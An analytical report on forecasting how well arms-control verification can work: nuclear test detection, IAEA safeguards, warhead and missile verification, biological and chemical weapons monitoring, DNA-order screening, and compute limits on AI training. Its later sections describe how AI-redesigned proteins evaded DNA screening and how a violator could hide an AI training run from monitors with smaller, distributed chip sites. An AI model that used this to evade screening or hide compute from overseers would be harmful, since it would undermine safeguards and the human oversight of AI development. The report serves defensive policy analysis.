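The value of four more inspections depended on how many earthquakes the network would fail to identify. Suppose a state carries out one secret test in a year, the test looks like an unidentified earthquake, and inspectors choose sites at random.

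| Unidentified earthquakes a year | Basis | Chance of visiting the test site with three inspections | With seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Middle of Romney's 1959 range | 1% | 2% |
| 12 | Within the US estimate for the Soviet Union by 1962 | 23% | 54% |
| 0 | Later finding | 100% | 100% |

These estimates cover slightly different areas and sizes of event, and inspectors who reach the right place may still find nothing. But the choice between three and seven inspections mattered much only if the middle estimate was right. Both numbers were too low to deter anyone under the 1959 estimate, and both would have been ample with the identification methods of 1970.

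A better forecast might not have saved the comprehensive ban. The Soviet government saw inspections as a cover for spying, and President Kennedy lacked the Senate support he wanted even for a ban that included more inspections. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal.

### What the network can detect now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimated the smallest events the main seismic stations could detect and locate with 90% probability. The worldwide threshold was magnitude 3.8, equivalent to an explosion of 0.22 kt in hard rock that carries seismic waves well, or 0.56 kt where the waves fade faster. In Asia, Europe and North Africa, the threshold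 was magnitude 3.4, or 0.09 to 0.22 kt. In many areas, stations within 1,600 km of an event had made monitoring up to ten times more sensitive than distant stations alone.

The CTBTO, which runs the network, gives a more cautious threshold of about 500 tonnes, or 0.5 kt, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). Floyd told reporters in April 2026 that the organisation is "way less confident" below that level, according to Rudaw. The network grew from 264 certified stations in early 2011 to 292 in June 2025 (CTBTO, 2025), so the more cautious figure does not mean it has deteriorated. Floyd's figure is a single round number for the whole world, and it is close to the National Research Council's figure for regions where waves fade fast.

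Muffling would raise these thresholds, but by less than Latter feared. The National Academies concluded that, even with full muffling, a violator in most of the northern continents would have to stay below 1 kt to keep the chance of detection to 10%.

In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, with a magnitude of about 2.75. China called the claim groundless. The National Research Council's formula for very small explosions in that region, m = 4.45 + log Y, gives a yield of about 20 tonnes if the test was not muffled. If muffling weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the yield would have been 400 to 800 tonnes. The CTBTO had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart but could not determine their cause. Liang reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a signal but could neither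 confirm nor refute the claim.

More sensitive analysis finds more seismic events but does not show what caused them. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's records for signals resembling those of 76 earlier events in the region. The official bulletin listed one event there, while his software found 30 candidates, twelve of them on 22 June. Most fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining. Analysts have not reviewed these candidates, but in earlier trials they accepted enough such candidates to lengthen the official list by 50% to 70%. If the network's detection threshold fell by one unit of magnitude, analysts would have about ten times as many events to explain.

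### Machine learning and small explosions

Machine learning can help with that extra work by sorting explosions from earthquakes. In *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026) trained a neural network on 9,000 recordings from the Pacific Northwest, divided equally among earthquakes, blasts and background noise. It classified 97.56% of 900 new recordings correctly, identifying 288 of the 300 blasts and mistaking eight of the 300 earthquakes for blasts.

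That 2.7% error rate would be a serious problem for a global network. About 210 seismic events above magnitude 3 occur worldwide each day. If the software got the same share of them wrong, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms a year. The recordings also had fairly clear signals and included no nuclear tests. Even if software of this kind made no errors, inspectors would still have to decide which explosions were nuclear, and mines use several million tonnes of chemical explosives a year.

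Researchers have few examples of nuclear tests for training software. *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors* describes a collection of 149,326 earthquake records and 3,523 nuclear records. The project reported an overall accuracy above 95%, but software that labeled every record an earthquake would be right 97.7% of the time, so the overall accuracy means little without the number of missed explosions.

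Many of those tests also took place at the same few sites, so software may learn to recognise the site instead of the explosion. To prevent this, *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination* (Barama, 2025) used separate locations for training and testing. The earlier *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network* held back the North Korean tests for the same kind of check. *Machine-Learning Event Classification in North-East China Using Augmented Data* (Jemberie, 2025), from the US Air Force's monitoring centre, added artificial records to make up for the shortage.

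A statistical method from Mark Hoggard and colleagues in Australia raised accuracy on known American tests from 82% to 99%, according to Newswise's *Nuclear tests detectable with 99% accuracy*. It also identified North Korean tests from 2016 and 2017 that earlier models had misclassified. It still classified a couple of explosions as earthquakes, Eos reports.

In a Los Alamos study, Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) tested how well a detector finds explosions when their signals overlap with those of earthquakes. They scaled down real recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones and inserted them into real recordings from a group of seismometers there. The detector found a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time in ordinary background noise, but only 37% of the time when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 km. In a similar test on earthquake swarms,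 detection of repeating events fell from 92% to 16%, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025).

The result contradicts a 2012 report, which was too optimistic about detection in concluding that earthquakes could not hide explosions. It matters less in practice than the drop in detection from 97% to 37% suggests. The explosion was about 300 times smaller than the CTBTO's 500-tonne threshold, and the team tested only one type of detector in one region. If ten such earthquakes a day each obscured 200 seconds of recordings, an explosion at a random moment would still have about a 96% chance of detection. Radioactive gas could also reveal the explosion.

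AI-assisted research will probably lower the detection threshold first where archives already hold records of past explosions, because the research there is mostly analysis of existing data. Identification will improve more slowly because there are few examples to learn from. Confirmation may not improve at all, since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only after nine more countries ratify it.

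### Finding undeclared facilities

A secret nuclear programme leaves signs such as new buildings, heat, traffic and unusual purchases. Monitors focus on the production of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that this stage needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while a state can do the final work on a weapon in small laboratories.

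Commercial satellites now take detailed pictures every day, and some measure heat. Intelligence agencies also use software to search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious orders. Analysts can turn to images when other evidence runs out. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, does this for the American accusation that China conducted a test there. But cameras cannot show what is under a roof, heat sensors register only the heat that escapes, and trade records omit what a state makes for itself.

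AI could soon make it much cheaper to combine evidence from sources such as images and trade data. Suppose one in 10,000 industrial buildings in a country hides a forbidden nuclear plant. Image software flags 80% of the buildings that hide plants and 2% of the others, while trade software flags 50% and 1%, respectively. If only one program flags a building, the chance that it hides a plant is at most 0.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is about 17%. But ordinary factories that look like nuclear plants may also buy similar equipment. If the trade software flagged 20% of the ordinary buildings that the image software had flagged, the chance would be only about 1%.

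A violator would respond by weakening each sign of its activity, using smaller sites and making fewer purchases abroad. How much AI will help with this is disputed.

### Will AI shrink a secret programme?

Allison and Herzog think AI and additive manufacturing (3D printing) could make a weapons programme much harder to detect. AI could replace some of the specialists a state would otherwise have to recruit. Computer models could replace some visible tests, and 3D printing could reduce the need for imported parts and conspicuous factories. Companies improve all these tools for commercial reasons, so progress does not depend on demand from weapons programmes. Detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis, as it did after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Allison and Herzog simulate this race between concealment and detection.

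The political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2025) is more sceptical. As Allison and Herzog summarise his argument, states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. Earlier technologies were complex, depended on skills learned through practice, and often went to states with weak institutions, all of which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from that earlier hardware because it is already in general use and can pass on practical skills. They compare it to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because drone pilots can crash a cheap machine and try again the same afternoon, whereas a nuclear programme has to coordinate many kinds of work over years. Montgomery's examples are also an imperfect guide, because they come from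 a time when no machine could answer an engineer's questions.

The two sides could both be partly right, because shortening a programme and shrinking it affect detection differently. Suppose a secret programme would take eight years, and monitors have a 20% chance of finding it in any year. They would find it before completion 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If two of those years were analysis and design, and AI made that work ten times faster, the programme would take 6.2 years and the overall chance of detection would fall to 75%. If smaller facilities also halved the yearly chance to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 48%.

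In this example, shrinkage does much more damage than speed and is also harder for AI to bring about. Advice from a chatbot does not remove the need to produce fissile material. A forecaster should therefore look for evidence that production itself is becoming less visible, and give less weight to AI scores on tests of nuclear knowledge.

### Safeguarding declared material

IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved anything between inspections. The material's radiation and weight are the signature, and measurement error limits what inspectors can detect.

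Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and the overall measurement error is 1%, or 10 kg. A loss has to be about 3.3 times the error, or 33 kg, for inspectors to detect it with 95% probability while raising false alarms only 5% of the time. The IAEA treats 8 kg as the approximate amount from which a state could make one weapon. Detecting a loss of 8 kg equally reliably would require cutting the error to 0.24%. Better software alone cannot do this if the error comes from the scales or from material stuck in pipes.

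AI can help sooner with the other evidence. Allison and Herzog report that the IAEA is already applying machine learning to remote monitoring and inspections. Software can search hours of camera footage for unusual activity, or compare a plant's readings with a computer model of how it should behave. These methods may reveal a diversion too small to show up in the accounts.

A state that wanted to avoid this scrutiny could deny access, as Iran did in June 2022 when it had 27 IAEA cameras removed. It could also move the work to an undeclared site, as Iraq did before 1991. Better safeguards at declared plants would then make satellites and trade data more important, so a forecaster should assess the two tasks together.

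### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors can verify limits on missiles by counting them, since missiles are large and fairly easy to recognise. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need proof that a sealed container held a real one. Detectors can measure the radiation from plutonium and uranium, but a detailed measurement may also reveal the warhead's design. Highly enriched uranium is harder to measure because it emits little radiation, so inspectors may have to send neutrons through the object and record what comes out.

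The plutonium checks that the United States, Russia and the IAEA abandoned in 2002 recorded the sensitive measurement but showed inspectors only a yes or no. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed to avoid recording it at all by having the host load each detector with a hidden number of counts before the inspection. If a real warhead would add 300 counts, the host loads 700. With a real warhead, the inspector then sees about 1,000 counts on every detector and learns nothing about the 300.

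A fake that added only 200 counts would bring the total to 900, 100 short of the expected 1,000. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so the shortfall would stand out. The inspector randomly assigns one of two sets of detectors to the declared warhead and the other to a reference warhead, to prevent the host from adjusting the hidden numbers to suit a fake. A host who tampered with one set would have a one-in-two chance of escaping detection each time, and a one-in-32 chance of escaping it five times in a row. Researchers at Princeton demonstrated the idea in 2016 with metal cubes instead of warheads.

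The method still needs a reference warhead that both sides believe is real, which computation cannot supply. AI-assisted research could first improve the simulations by testing thousands of hypothetical fake warheads to see which would pass, and by searching for ways a measurement might leak secrets. The same simulations could help a cheat design a more convincing fake. Hosts may also prefer methods that never record the sensitive numbers, in case future AI could extract more from old data.

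### Tracking missiles and submarines

Mobile missile launchers are large vehicles that show up in photographs and on radar, which works at night and through cloud. Satellites can miss them because they move. If a launcher travels at up to 30 km an hour and satellites pass every six hours, it could be anywhere within 180 km of its last known position, an area of about 100,000 square km. Hourly passes would reduce this to about 2,800 square km. Software can search the images faster, but only more satellites or other sensors can shorten the time between images.

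Submarines are harder to track because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Navies mainly listen for them, and a quiet submarine may be no louder than the sea around it. A day after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 km an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 180,000 square km. AI could first help by improving the analysis of faint sounds and combining reports from many sensors, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensors.

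States would probably respond with decoys, more frequent movement and better cover on land, and with quieter submarines that stay in protected waters. These measures are meant mainly to protect the weapons from attack, but they can also make verification harder.

Better tracking helps verification by making it harder to hide extra launchers, but it could also help an enemy destroy the permitted ones. A state that expects some of its missiles to survive a first strike can wait in a crisis. If it loses that confidence, it may build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner. The table below shows how good tracking would have to be to threaten a force of 50 mobile launchers, assuming an attacker finds each one independently.

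| Chance of locating each launcher at a given moment | Average number not located | Chance of locating all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | Practically zero |
| 80% | 10 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

Verification can work with much weaker tracking than a surprise attack requires. Monitors can repeat surveys until a low chance of success in each adds up to a high chance overall, while an attacker needs to locate nearly every launcher at once. When tracking ability is between these two levels, satellites can support a treaty without making a surprise attack look attractive. Tracking may improve past this range quickly, though, because launchers do not evade detection independently, and a new sensor that finds one may find most of the others.

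Negotiators can also design a treaty so that each side can count the other's weapons without tracking them. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of its launcher shelters so that satellites could count the vehicles inside. Missile submarines are easy to count in port, so inspectors don't have to follow them at sea. Such arrangements would still work if AI improved tracking, but they would not stop a state from tracking the same weapons with its own sensors. A government that expects its launchers to become easy to find during the life of a treaty may therefore refuse to limit their number, even if the same sensors would make the limit easier to verify.

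## Forecasting detection for biological and chemical agreements

A secret nuclear programme has to produce fissile material, which usually takes a large plant. Biological weapons need no comparable plant, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of an organism from a tiny sample, using the same equipment that makes vaccines and food ingredients. A state therefore does not need a stockpile. Chemical weapons take larger quantities of material, but much of the equipment and many of the ingredients are in everyday industrial use.

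Whether biological research is legal often depends only on its purpose. A laboratory that studies how a disease spreads could be preparing a vaccine or a weapon, and the two projects might look the same for months. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the critical weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans these weapons.

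Forecasters can express the threshold for detecting a nuclear test in kilotons, but biology has no equivalent unit. They should instead ask how well a sign distinguishes forbidden work from permitted work. Suppose 80% of weapons programmes buy a certain kind of fermenter, and so do 40% of vaccine makers. Seeing the purchase only doubles the odds that the buyer has a weapons programme, and software that spots every purchase would not make each one stronger evidence. A sign that appeared in 80% of weapons programmes and 1% of vaccine makers would multiply the odds by 80.

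The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the convention. In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected the truth within a year, but the proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Matthew Meselson and colleagues visited the city, interviewed families and compared the victims' whereabouts with wind records. Their 1994 paper in *Science* showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Faster analysis would not have helped much before 1992, because the investigators could not get the data.

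### Inspectors for chemicals, none for biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states declare relevant plants, and OPCW inspectors visit them and can take samples. In 2019 roughly 5,000 industrial plants were open to inspection, and inspectors made 241 visits. At that rate they would visit an average plant about once every 20 years, though they visit riskier plants more often.

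AI could help the OPCW choose which plants to inspect. If inspectors picked at random, a plant breaking the rules would have about a 22% chance of a visit within five years. If software that compared declarations made such plants four times as likely to be picked each year, the chance would rise to 66%. But the software could rank only declared plants. Syria declared 27 chemical weapons sites after joining the convention in 2013. When the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected there were more than 100.

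The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its 189 members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, outbreaks and defence research, but these are voluntary. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, count 60 members that reported every year from 2020 and 53 that did not report in that period, including 35 that had never reported since the system began in 1987. They attribute the gaps more to shortages of staff and records than to political resistance, which suggests that software for drafting and checking reports could help.

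### The American proposal for AI verification

Negotiators spent years on a legally binding system of declarations and visits for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He presented it as a response to risky research, which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

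The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no document explained how the system would work. At a side event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, trace the source of an attack and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker claim than Trump's. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account by a long-standing observer of the convention's meetings, adds that the speakers avoided questions about how to show that such a system worked.

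In 2022, the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification among its topics. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day. Talks continued in 2026. By the end of the August session, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That included most of the text on what a proposed new group on compliance and verification would discuss.

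Progress on the text is a poor predictor of the outcome, because members can still reject the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification passage. The working group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message to the session that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

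Even if the session succeeds, it will create another forum for discussing verification. The treaty's next review conference is in 2027, and the working group's chair warned in August that some decisions might otherwise have to wait for the following one, in 2032. An AI tool ready in 2028 could therefore have no role under the treaty for years.

### What AI could verify

Specialists disagree about how useful AI would be, but Fluegel finds none who expect it to fill the convention's verification gap by itself. They are most hopeful about using it to find leads. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that software could compare national reports with budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers, then pass anything odd to a human analyst. The analyst might notice, for example, that a busy laboratory had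 suddenly stopped publishing.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that their work had become secret. But a biology laboratory might also stop publishing because it lost a grant or signed a contract with a drug company. Smith and colleagues warn that preprints, social media and genetic databases are incomplete and easy to misread without context.

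Of the 113 members that submitted reports in the year covered by the convention's 2025 annual report, 74 restricted access to them. Software that used only public reports would cover 39 of the 189 members, about a fifth. It would also tend to raise more questions about states that publish their reports than about those that don't.

Trade records have a different weakness, since the people who supply them may want to deceive the software. An export-control official told Smith and colleagues that an AI tool for licensing might have to stay internal, because outsiders could feed it misleading data. Chemical trade data are easier to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare imports and exports of certain chemicals, so software can compare the exporting state's figures with the importing state's. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has built a prototype shared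 ledger to help resolve mismatches.

Monitoring production directly could give stronger evidence. Researchers in Hamburg are training an AI model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process, so that it can flag a possible switch to a different strain. They also want to keep the company's process confidential. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as early-stage work. If it succeeds and states agree to install it, inspectors could check that a plant makes what it declares without learning how. The neutron detector used under the INF Treaty limited what inspectors learned in a similar way.

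No list of facilities to monitor would be complete. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that monitoring only the highest-security laboratories would miss threats from ordinary laboratories or from a network of small ones with AI design tools. They propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict on compliance with a graded scale, partly because some states fall short because they lack money. That would make assessments fairer, but a determined violator with good paperwork could score well.

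In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) is more optimistic about the technology. He points out that negotiators in 2001 lacked today's open-source methods and techniques for tracing microbes. He also sees a gap between what is technically possible and how the convention's members view it, and better AI could widen that gap.

### Tracing an engineered organism to its maker

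Engineers' design habits leave patterns in DNA that software can learn to recognize. Alley and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, trained a model on DNA sequences that laboratories had deposited in a public collection. Given a new sequence from one of more than 1,300 laboratories, the model identified the right laboratory 70% of the time and ranked it in the top ten 85% of the time. A public competition, which Crook and colleagues (2022) describe in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, raised both figures by about ten percentage points.

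Every sequence in these tests came from a laboratory already in the collection. A secret weapons laboratory would probably not have deposited anything. If there were a 50% chance that the real maker was missing, a model with 80% accuracy would name the right laboratory only 40% of the time. It could still help investigators rule out innocent laboratories, provided the maker had not imitated somebody else's work.

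Real investigations also need more than a genetic match. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI collected more than 1,000 samples for comparison and took almost seven years to name a culprit. A National Research Council review in 2011 concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material came from. AI could now make the genetic analysis much faster, but investigators would still need comparison samples, which a foreign government could refuse to supply.

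### Sampling air and wastewater

Environmental sampling can reveal an attack or a leak, but usually not the research before it. Since 2003, the United States has run BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Staff take the filters to laboratories, so a result arrives 12 to 36 hours after exposure. The US Government Accountability Office (*Biosurveillance*, 2015) counted 149 positive results up to 2014, none of them from an attack. Some harmless organisms in the soil and air are closely related to the ones BioWatch looks for and can trigger a positive result. The office also found that the government lacked reliable information on how large an attack the system could detect.

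Wastewater sampling monitors a whole city cheaply. In *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*, Peccia and colleagues (2020) measured the COVID-19 virus in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut, during the first wave. The sludge signal ran six to eight days ahead of the published test results, but at most two days ahead of the same results sorted by swab date. Most of the lead was therefore due to slow reporting of the tests.

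That study looked for a known virus. To find an unknown one, a laboratory can sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search it for something unusual. Suppose one fragment in ten million comes from the new virus when 1% of the city is infected, and analysts need 100 such fragments to be confident. They would have to read a billion fragments. If sequencing became ten times cheaper, they could read ten billion for the same money and find the virus when only 0.1% of people were infected. With infections doubling every five days, that would be about 17 days sooner.

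AI is more likely to help first with recognising unfamiliar or engineered sequences, because that is mostly analysis, while the price of sequencing depends on machines and chemicals, and sample collection depends on people and vehicles. If processing a sample takes ten days, cutting that to two saves eight days, about half the time saved by the tenfold fall in sequencing price. Neither improvement would show whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

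### Chemical forensics and the OPCW's plans for AI

Chemicals carry traces of their origin too, because each production route and batch of ingredients leaves characteristic impurities. In 2020 OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, partly because impurities in the samples matched those expected from Syria's stockpile. They could make the comparison because Syria had declared its stockpile and handed it over for destruction a few years earlier. Inspectors have no such reference for an undeclared programme, and better software cannot create one.

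The OPCW has moved further towards using AI than anyone has under the biological convention. It held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024 and set up a group of experts in January 2025. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), recommends digitising old and new declarations so that software can search them for inconsistencies, while people still make the judgements. The experts also see uses for AI in planning inspections and training inspectors.

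AI could also help chemists identify an unfamiliar substance. They usually measure its spectrum, a pattern that depends on its structure, and compare it with a library of known spectra. A new chemical may not be in the library, but a model could predict its spectrum. The OPCW's experts think models built for particular tasks could make detection faster and more sensitive, and they want independent checks of claims about these models. A forecaster can reasonably expect this use of AI early, since the work is mostly analysis and the OPCW already has a network of designated laboratories that could test it.

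The same report warns of changes that would help a violator. AI can plan how to make chemicals, and automated laboratories can run experiments for remote customers. As these services spread, a weapons programme might need fewer skilled chemists and less equipment of its own, both of which monitors look for as signs. The experts note that such laboratories are still most common in advanced research, so forecasters have time to watch how quickly they spread.

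### DNA-order screening and its repair

Many biology projects begin with an order for custom-made DNA. Suppliers that screen their orders use software to compare each one with known dangerous sequences, and staff review the matches. This screening checks customers and does not verify what a state is doing, since a government could make its own DNA. But it is the best-documented case of AI weakening a biological detection method and then helping to repair it.

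In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and several partner organisations used publicly available AI software to redesign proteins of concern. The new versions differed from the originals but might still have worked in the same way, and four screening tools could not detect them reliably. The researchers warned the tools' developers before publishing, and after updates the tools caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team estimated this likelihood by computer and did not make the proteins, so the study does not show how many of them were dangerous.

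AI has both defeated DNA screening and improved it, so a forecast of either one alone would have been right. A negotiator needs to know how long the gap between the two would last. Microsoft's researchers estimated that the repair effort took about ten months. Suppose that developing the update took seven of those months and testing and installing it took three, and that a new design tool defeats the screening every two years.

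| Assumption | Time between failures | Time to develop and install a repair | Share of the time that screening is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24 months | 7 + 3 months | 42% |
| AI doubles the pace of both design and repair | 12 months | 3.5 + 3 months | 54% |
| Suppliers also install repairs in two weeks | 12 months | 3.5 + 0.5 months | 33% |

In the second row, AI helps both sides equally, but the screening is out of date more often because installation takes as long as before. A forecaster should therefore estimate when an independent test will next find a serious failure, and how many months later suppliers handling 90% of orders will have installed a repair. Microsoft's team found this failure before anyone is known to have exploited it, but a forecast should allow for a violator finding the next one first.

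Detection also depends on how many suppliers screen their orders. If those that screen handle 80% of orders and catch 97% of the dangerous ones they receive, the system catches 78% of all dangerous orders. Perfect software would raise that to only 80%, while extending the current software to 95% of orders would raise it to 92%. These figures assume that dangerous orders are spread evenly among suppliers, which is optimistic because a violator would have reason to avoid the ones that screen. Free tools such as the Common Mechanism, from the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, make screening cheaper for small suppliers, but governments may have to require screening before the remaining suppliers adopt it.

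## Forecasting verification for limits on AI training

Limits on AI training would face the same problem as DNA-order screening, but more directly, because AI would keep changing the means of checking the limits on AI itself.

Most proposals limit computation because outsiders can observe it more easily than other parts of AI development. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

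### What states would declare and check

Under a typical agreement, states would declare in advance any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. The other parties would check the declaration against chip counts, electricity use and the chips' own records. In Daley's version, national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match.

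Monitors would have to find every chip that could train a model and confirm that the chips they know about do only what their owners declared. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls the first task completeness and the second correctness.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Only four specify thresholds, and those for banning training outright range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²² and register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. Monitors would check compliance with that restriction through interviews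 and whistleblowers, because metering electricity would not detect a new idea.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

Each chip draws about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, according to Parshall's figures. The site would draw 51 megawatts (MW), about as much as 43,000 American homes.

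Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, it will be 27 times smaller after three years, and about 1,200 chips drawing 1.9 MW will be enough to reach that capability.

This answer changes greatly with the estimated rate. Parshall assumes a threefold yearly fall today, and a 1.5-fold fall under a treaty that restricts research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate ninefold yearly progress in software, but they include refinements after a model's main training, which a violator could also use. AI may also be raising the rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI makes software progress about 2.2 times as fast, which would turn a threefold yearly fall into an elevenfold one (3^2.2).

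| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Chips needed after three years | Power | Time until the site draws less than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Treaty restricts research | 9,500 | 15 MW | 4 years |
| 3-fold | Parshall's rate for today | 1,200 | 1.9 MW | 1.5 years |
| 9-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse, with later refinements | 44 | 0.07 MW | 9 months |
| 11-fold | Threefold rate, sped up by AI | 23 | 0.04 MW | 8 months |

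The last column matters because satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 MW. Newer chips would reduce the site's power use further. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, which would cut the 1.9 MW in the second row to about 0.5 MW. The last row is probably too pessimistic for monitors, since it assumes that a violator matches the pace of the fastest laboratories, which keep many of their methods secret.

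If the threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations, it also permits more capable models every year. At the threefold rate, a run just below the threshold in three years would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations to train today. Daley adds that "reasoning" models can gain abilities without a new training run, by calculating for longer when people use them.

Three chips could reach Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about 90 days. The parties could lower such a threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring more ordinary research under monitoring.

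Restricting research would slow the decline but would give a patient violator more time to finish a run. Parshall calculates that, at today's rate of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Under a treaty that slowed progress, the longest run worth starting would be about two years. About 3,900 chips could then complete the run in the example while drawing 6 MW, which is below the 10 MW mark from the first day, though monitors would have two years to find the chips instead of 90 days.

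### Finding undeclared chips

Monitors would start with an inventory of advanced chips. They could track new chips from the factory because the supply chain is concentrated, but they would also have to locate the chips that companies have already sold. A US-Chinese agreement would need reliable production figures from both countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China has ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows it to buy, because it is building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

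If some chips are missing from the inventory, their electricity use may still reveal them. Conventional training keeps all its chips in one building because they exchange results constantly. Newer methods let separate groups of chips exchange updates less often, so a developer can spread a training run over many small sites. Each site then draws less power and is harder to notice.

Parshall examined how well US electricity data could reveal such sites. The smallest he considered holds 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, the same amount of power as 20 homes. Most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly that steady, so a small site with its own meter would stand out.

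A site that shares a meter with a much larger business would not, and inspectors would have to visit businesses chosen at random. The table shows how many visits they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years.

| Size of the hidden run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year | Visits a year in Parshall's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |
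| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |

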